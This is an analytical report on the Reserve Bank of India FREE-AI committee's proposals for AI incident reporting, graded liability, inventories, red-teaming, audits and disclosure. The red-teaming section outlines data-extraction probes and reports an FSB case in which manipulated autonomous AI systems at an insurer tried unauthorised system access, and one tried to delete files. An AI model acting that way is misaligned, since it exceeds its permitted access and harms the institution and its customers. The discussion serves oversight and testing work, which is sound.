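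Asking for both dates is useful because the gap between them shows how long a fault went unnoticed. The fields on impact are weaker. An institution would rate the impact as low, moderate or high, without definitions, and tick whether the affected people were internal or external, so an error affecting one customer could be recorded the same way as one affecting a million. The form has no fields for the number of customers affected, their losses or any compensation. It also has no field for the model version, which a regulator would need to trace a faulty update.

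The committee also set no threshold for reporting. Its definition of an incident covers events that may cause harm, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition quoted in a footnote covers only events that lead to harm. The committee's broader wording would capture near misses, but it might also capture every misleading answer from a chatbot. Banks would either send the regulator thousands of trivial reports or set their own cut-offs, which would make the totals hard to compare.

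There is also no fixed deadline. Institutions would report "as soon as possible", with the time allowed depending on severity. The RBI's existing rules on cyber incidents are stricter. Kawale reported that the November directions require non-bank payment operators to report attacks and outages within six hours of detection. That rule presumably already covers a prompt injection attack on such an operator. The six-hour limit would be harder to apply to drift, because staff may need weeks to establish that a model has deteriorated, and it is unclear when they have "detected" it. A workable scheme could set a short deadline for a first notice and a longer one for the explanation. The sample form would suit a first notice, since it has room for a preliminary cause and lets the institution attach a detailed report if it has one.

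The RBI does not appear to have set up AI incident reporting by early December 2026. Under its June draft, institutions should periodically review their oversight arrangements, including incidents and near misses, but need not report these to the RBI. EconoTimes's coverage of the final guidance mentioned no such requirement. Legal 500, a legal publisher, warned that silence or delay could bring stricter supervision, but expected smaller lenders and fintechs to be slower to adopt the non-binding framework. Recommendation 22 includes fintechs, but the RBI does not regulate all of them.

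### Graded liability

Institutions may hesitate to report failures if they expect punishment. The committee therefore proposed that a report should not by itself lead to a penalty, as long as the institution discloses everything and corrects the problem in time. Recommendation 8 applies the same leniency to the supervisor's wider response to a failure.

"Graded liability" is a slightly misleading name, because only the supervisor's response is graded. The institution must compensate customers for any loss, even if it took every precaution. An institution that had safeguards such as incident reporting, root cause analysis, red-teaming and independent audits would get a chance to correct a first failure before facing full supervisory action. It would lose this treatment after repeated breaches, gross negligence or a failure to fix a known problem.

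The committee did not define a first failure. The term could mean an institution's first failure, a particular model's first or the first of a particular kind. If it means a model's first, a bank with 40 models might claim 40 first failures. The committee mentioned severity when discussing penalties for repeated failures, but did not state whether a first failure that emptied thousands of accounts would qualify for leniency. Supervisors have some room to decide, because the committee said only that a first failure should not "automatically" trigger full action.

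The argument for leniency is strongest for faults that only the institution can see. Suppose a bank discovers a biased model, expects a penalty of ₹10 crore (100 million rupees) if the RBI learns of it, and estimates a one-in-five chance of that happening if it stays silent. Staying silent has an expected cost of ₹2 crore, while reporting costs ₹10 crore if the RBI punishes every failure. Waiving the penalty for banks that report makes reporting cheaper than silence, provided the RBI still punishes banks that conceal faults. The waiver also removes a reason for banks to avoid looking for faults.

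Critics could reply that a bank will spend less on prevention if its first failure brings little penalty. The safeguards partly answer this, because the bank has to pay for them before it can qualify for lenient treatment. The duty to compensate customers is a less reliable deterrent. If a faulty model overcharges 100,000 borrowers by ₹50 each, the bank gains ₹50 lakh (5 million rupees), and few borrowers will notice or complain. Other losses are hard to measure, such as the income a shopkeeper loses when wrongly refused a loan. The committee neither proposed that banks seek out affected customers nor explained how customers should prove a loss.

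Leniency seems worth offering for hidden faults such as bias and drift, but it is less useful when an autonomous system sends money to the wrong people, because customers will report that themselves. The RBI could therefore reserve leniency for banks that report a problem before a supervisor or customer finds it. The committee listed incident reporting among the safeguards but did not set this condition.

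### The comparison with aviation

The committee cited aviation as the inspiration for prompt reporting, without naming a particular scheme. The best-known aviation scheme is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report hazards and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the information with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

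The FAA will also generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and operators must report accidents separately to the National Transportation Safety Board.

The committee's proposal is similarly lenient toward first-time offenders but does not separate the body that receives reports from the body that punishes. A bank would send its report to a financial regulator on a form that names the submitting officer. The committee suggested gathering the data in a repository run by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, but the hub is an RBI subsidiary, so banks may not regard it as independent.

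Copying the American aviation system in full would not work, because a regulator has to know which bank harmed its customers to make sure it compensates them. The system is better suited to near misses and minor faults. Banks could report serious incidents to the RBI by a fixed deadline and send the rest to a neutral body that removed the banks' names. That body could also accept reports from individual employees, as NASA does. An analyst who notices that a lending model has gone wrong may have more reason to report it than the bank does, but the committee's form provides no way for anyone to report except through the institution.

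## Assurance: inventories, red-teaming, audits, disclosure and standing oversight

Recommendations 23 to 26, the assurance part of the framework, cover AI inventories, audits, public disclosure and a testing toolkit. They are meant to show which AI systems institutions use and whether those systems work properly, before a system fails and regulators receive an incident report. Red-teaming (Recommendation 20) belongs with them because it supplies evidence that auditors need, although the committee placed it under protection. Recommendation 9 would create bodies to keep the framework up to date.

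### What an institution would record

Under Recommendation 23, each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems, update it at least every six months and have it ready for supervisors and auditors. The Reserve Bank of India committee listed five kinds of information for the inventory. The examples in the table are for an imaginary credit model.

| Field | What the institution records | Example |
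|---|---|---|
| Model | Type, purpose and business area | Machine-learning model that scores personal loan applicants |
| Use | How the institution deploys it | Rejects low scores and passes the rest to a loan officer |
| Dependencies | Vendors, cloud providers, data sources and other outside components | One vendor, one cloud provider and credit bureau records |
| Risk level | Low, medium or high under the board's policy | High |
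| Complaints | Number, nature and outcome, and whether the institution changed the system | 40 complaints about refusals, six decisions reversed, one input removed |

The recommendation itself adds "target groups", and the glossary adds performance. The supporting text for Recommendation 16 also calls for a model inventory with design features and performance benchmarks. The committee did not say whether this is the same document. A single register would be simpler and would avoid conflicting records of the same model.

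The inventory's complaints field could show a supervisor that customers keep challenging the same system. But customers who don't know that a model refused them a loan will complain about the refusal without mentioning AI. Unless the bank's staff trace each complaint to the system involved, the inventory will undercount complaints.

Six months is also a long time between inventory updates. A chatbot launched the week after one update could talk to customers for almost half a year before the bank lists it. Since every AI product is supposed to go through the bank's approval process, the bank could add each product to the inventory on approval.

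The inventory is due before the board policy that sets its risk levels, but institutions can base provisional ratings on the committee's examples and revise those ratings once the board adopts a policy.

### Seeing the whole sector

A lender's inventory cannot show how many other lenders use the same model. If 30 lenders buy a credit model from one vendor, each inventory will list that vendor, and none will look unusual. A database that pooled the entries would reveal the concentration, even without the lenders' names.

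In Recommendation 23, the committee therefore also asked regulators to build a sector-wide repository of anonymised information on the types and numbers of models in use, high-risk uses, critical dependencies, model failures and ethical breaches. It suggested expanding the EmTech Repository, the Innovation Hub database it also had in mind for incident reports.

Concentration matters because lenders that share a model also share its mistakes. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse a given creditworthy applicant is 1 in 100,000 (0.1^5). If all five use the same model with the same data and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 10.

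Anonymity makes the data harder to interpret. Thirty small co-operative banks depending on one vendor probably matter less to financial stability than three of the largest banks doing so, so the repository would need a measure of each institution's size. But India has few very large banks, and size combined with a list of models might identify them. Supervisors who found a worrying concentration could check the inventories, which name the institutions, but this would be slow if the vendor's model had just failed.

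The entries would also have to name the underlying model, since two vendors may sell different products built on the same one. They would still miss some of what the committee called model herding, where models at different institutions behave alike because they rely on shared data or design. For example, two lenders could build their own models from the same credit bureau's records and refuse the same people. The glossary defines model correlation by comparing how models perform on the same datasets, which cannot be done from a list of models. Regulators could instead send lenders the same invented loan applications and compare their decisions.

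The committee also suggested that industry bodies could develop a "Responsible AI Adoption Score or Index" for the sector. Such an index would be hard to interpret if it combined how much AI institutions use with how carefully they use it, because either could raise the score.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. The committee's reason was that harm from AI sometimes becomes visible only after it has affected several people. It gave the example of a model that has memorised customer data and leaks account numbers or transaction details when someone queries it in an unintended way. Testers might ask a chatbot to complete a partial account number, or plant invented account numbers in the training data and then try to make the model repeat them.

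The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has published a case involving autonomous AI systems at a large life insurer. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), tests showed that people could manipulate these systems into trying to enter other systems without authorisation, and one tried to delete data files.

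The committee wanted institutions to red-team medium- and high-risk systems at least every six months and low-risk systems at least once before deployment. It also wanted them to test again before a major update, after discovering a vulnerability, or when the operating environment or regulatory requirements changed.

These minimums appear only in the supporting text. Recommendation 20 calls for testing in proportion to risk and says that institutions should consider trigger-based tests. The policy outline in Annexure V calls for "continuous" red-teaming. The recommendation also calls for more frequent tests of higher-risk models, but the supporting text sets the same minimum for medium and high risk.

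The committee did not define "major update" or specify who should do the testing. Following the US standards agency NIST, its glossary defines red-teaming as a simulated attack on an organisation to assess its security. A team that followed this definition closely would look for data leaks but might never check a credit model for unfair refusals. The team could check for these by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's address.

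Institutions would document the findings and their fixes for auditors and supervisors, and share the main lessons with the sector. The timing matters because a bank that describes a weakness in a shared chatbot before the vendor has fixed it may help attackers as well as the other banks that use it.

### What auditors would certify

Recommendation 24 divides an AI audit into three parts. The input audit certifies that the data is accurate, unbiased and collected in line with data regulations. The model audit certifies that the model's design, training and decision logic suit its purpose and that it can withstand manipulation. The output audit certifies that the model's decisions are explainable, fair, consistent and compliant. Auditors would also check that core systems have a continuity plan and that people can override critical decisions.

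Internal auditors would audit AI systems first, in proportion to risk. A document summariser might need only a minimal audit, but a system used for credit decisions would need a detailed one. The committee was less consistent about when to use outside auditors. The supporting text says they "can provide necessary assurance" where the risk is particularly high or the institution lacks expertise. The recommendation says outside audits "should be undertaken" for high-risk or complex uses. A small lender with a medium-risk chatbot and no AI specialists would have a reason to hire an outside auditor under the supporting text, but not under the recommendation unless the chatbot counts as complex.

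Under the stronger wording, if credit underwriting is high-risk, each of the roughly 80 underwriting applications in the 2025 survey would have needed an outside audit, when few institutions regularly audited their AI. The committee also wanted outside auditors to be independent but did not define "independent". At a minimum, a consultancy that helped build a model should not audit it.

An auditor cannot certify anything as "unbiased" without an agreed measure of fairness. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from a city and another 1,000 from a rural district. 800 city applicants and 600 rural applicants would repay, and a model predicts every case correctly. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, so the model is fair by one common measure. But it is biased if fairness means equal approval rates, because it approves 80% of city applicants and 60% of rural ones. To approve 70% of each, the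 bank would have to refuse 100 city applicants who would repay and lend to 100 rural applicants who would default.

Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They could also disagree in the input audit, because data that accurately records the difference in repayment is unbiased in one sense but will produce unequal approval rates. The glossary defines fairness as freedom from "undesirable bias or discrimination" but does not identify which biases are undesirable.

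Until AI auditors have an equivalent of the accounting standards that company auditors check against, they would do better to report figures than to issue certificates. They can determine whether records match their source documents, which groups the data underrepresents, and how error rates differ between groups. The committee asked supervisors to develop their own audit frameworks, with guidance on what to audit and how to assess it. That guidance would be the natural place to choose the fairness measures.

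### One year for a credit model

Suppose a bank uses a high-risk credit-underwriting model throughout 2027. It installs a major update in March and discovers a vulnerability in August.

| Control | What the committee's advice would require in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Inventory | At least two updates |
| Regular red-teaming | At least two exercises |
| Triggered red-teaming | Two more, before the March update and after the August discovery |
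| Internal audit | A detailed audit, with no stated frequency |
| Outside audit | An independent audit, with no stated frequency |
| Audit framework | A review at least every two years, so possibly none in 2027 |

The bank would red-team the model at least four times in the year, but it could go that whole year without an outside audit and still claim to be following the recommendation, because the committee asked for "periodic" audits without saying how often. The committee was more specific about how often an institution should review its audit framework.

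The order of these checks matters too. An outside audit in February would examine a model that the bank was about to change. An audit soon after the March update could cover the new version and check whether the bank had fixed the problems its red team found. The RBI could require this by having major updates trigger audits as well as red-teaming, and by setting a maximum interval between audits for models that rarely change.

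### Public disclosure and the compliance toolkit

Inventories and audit reports would go to supervisors. In Recommendation 25, the committee asked institutions to report on their AI to the public as well, in their annual reports and on their websites. They might describe their governance, where they use AI, their ethical guidelines, their consumer protection measures and the complaints they have handled. The committee compared this to the disclosures companies already make on climate risk and cybersecurity, and hoped it would encourage responsible practices.

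Most of these items describe policies, which a bank can publish without following. Complaint figures are closer to evidence of results, but they are easy to misread. A bank with 500 complaints may have more customers than one with 50, or may have made complaining easier. Complaints per 100,000 AI decisions, and the share the bank upheld, would allow a fairer comparison. The committee's list is open-ended, but it does not mention audit findings, error rates or AI incidents.

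Regulators would specify a common format. Without one, banks would choose whatever makes them look best. Disclosure has the same sequencing problem as the inventory. It is due in the short term, but the board policy and consumer protection framework it would describe are due in the medium term, so the first disclosures may contain little more than plans.

Recommendation 26 proposes a toolkit that institutions could use to test their own models for accuracy, fairness, transparency and similar qualities. A self-regulatory organisation or other industry body would develop and maintain it. Its use would be voluntary, though the committee wanted regulators to encourage it strongly, especially among small and mid-sized institutions. Other companies could offer tests based on the toolkit, without regulatory endorsement.

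The developers could build on existing toolkits. The committee's reference list includes IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox and one from the Indian technology company Infosys. A shared set of tests would be most useful to a small lender that buys a credit model and has no data scientists to examine it.

A good result would still prove only that the model passed particular tests on particular data. A lender could test it on last year's applicants and miss a change in this year's. If the toolkit offered several fairness measures, the lender could report whichever one its model did best on. Software also cannot establish whether employees review the cases they are supposed to. The committee acknowledged some of these limits and described the toolkit as a "baseline confidence level" that does not replace an institution's own validation or relieve it of responsibility.

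### The Standing Committee and the sector body

Recommendation 9 proposes a Standing Committee under the RBI, with members from the central bank, the financial sector, universities, technology and law. As AI changes, the committee would advise the RBI on new opportunities and risks and assess whether existing rules still suit the technology.

The committee called this body "permanent" but gave it an initial five-year term, with a review and a sunset clause. It could dissolve after that term unless the maturity of AI adoption justified an extension. A sunset clause discourages a committee from continuing out of habit, but maturity is an odd test. If banks relied on AI for most lending by 2031, the need for advice could be greater than it is now. The supporting text also does not mention consumer representatives among the members. Leaving them out would repeat a gap in the FREE-AI committee's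 own consultations.

Recommendation 9 also proposes a separate institution for the financial sector to monitor AI risks, coordinate across the sector, and issue standards and audit benchmarks. It would be a spoke of the IndiaAI Safety Institute, the national hub for research on safe AI. In August 2025, the committee described plans to put the institute into operation with research institutions and industry partners.

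This sector body could settle the fairness question by choosing measures for auditors to use. The timing would work, because Recommendation 9 is short-term and the audit framework is medium-term. But the committee did not say who would own or fund the body, or whether lenders would have to follow its standards. It is also unclear whether the body would be separate from the AI institute for training and research that the RBI would set up under Recommendation 11.

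The EmTech Repository predates the committee's report, but it is unclear whether the RBI had expanded it to track AI, as proposed, by December 2026. It is also unclear whether the Standing Committee, the sector body, the disclosure format or the industry toolkit existed by then.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The RBI can now also draw on international guidance. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) appeared as a draft on 10 June, with 12 practices for financial institutions, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI through its lifecycle. The final version followed on 15 October. Like the FREE-AI recommendations, the practices are not binding.

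The two documents overlap considerably. DIGIT lists practices for keeping records of AI use, assessing risks before and after deployment, monitoring performance and managing reliance on outside suppliers. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden read the June draft as a reason for institutions to consider keeping a centralised AI inventory. A bank that operates in several countries could probably use one inventory to follow both sets of advice.

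The FSB revised its advice on autonomous systems between June and October. According to *全球金融监管标准制定机构呼吁：银行、企业要加强对AI智能体的人工监管* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, it dropped a suggestion that institutions treat AI as a "virtual employee". It strengthened its advice on human oversight in the final version, which states that institutions should specify, according to risk, when a system must get a person's approval before continuing. The FREE-AI committee also wanted institutions to define which tasks need human oversight, but did not specify that approval should come before the action.

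The committee went further on assurance than the FSB. As DIGIT summarises them, the FSB's 12 practices do not call for outside audits, public disclosure or a sector-wide repository, or set a minimum interval for testing. The FSB addressed its practices to institutions, whereas the repository and the disclosure format are jobs for a regulator, so the RBI would have to look elsewhere for examples of either.
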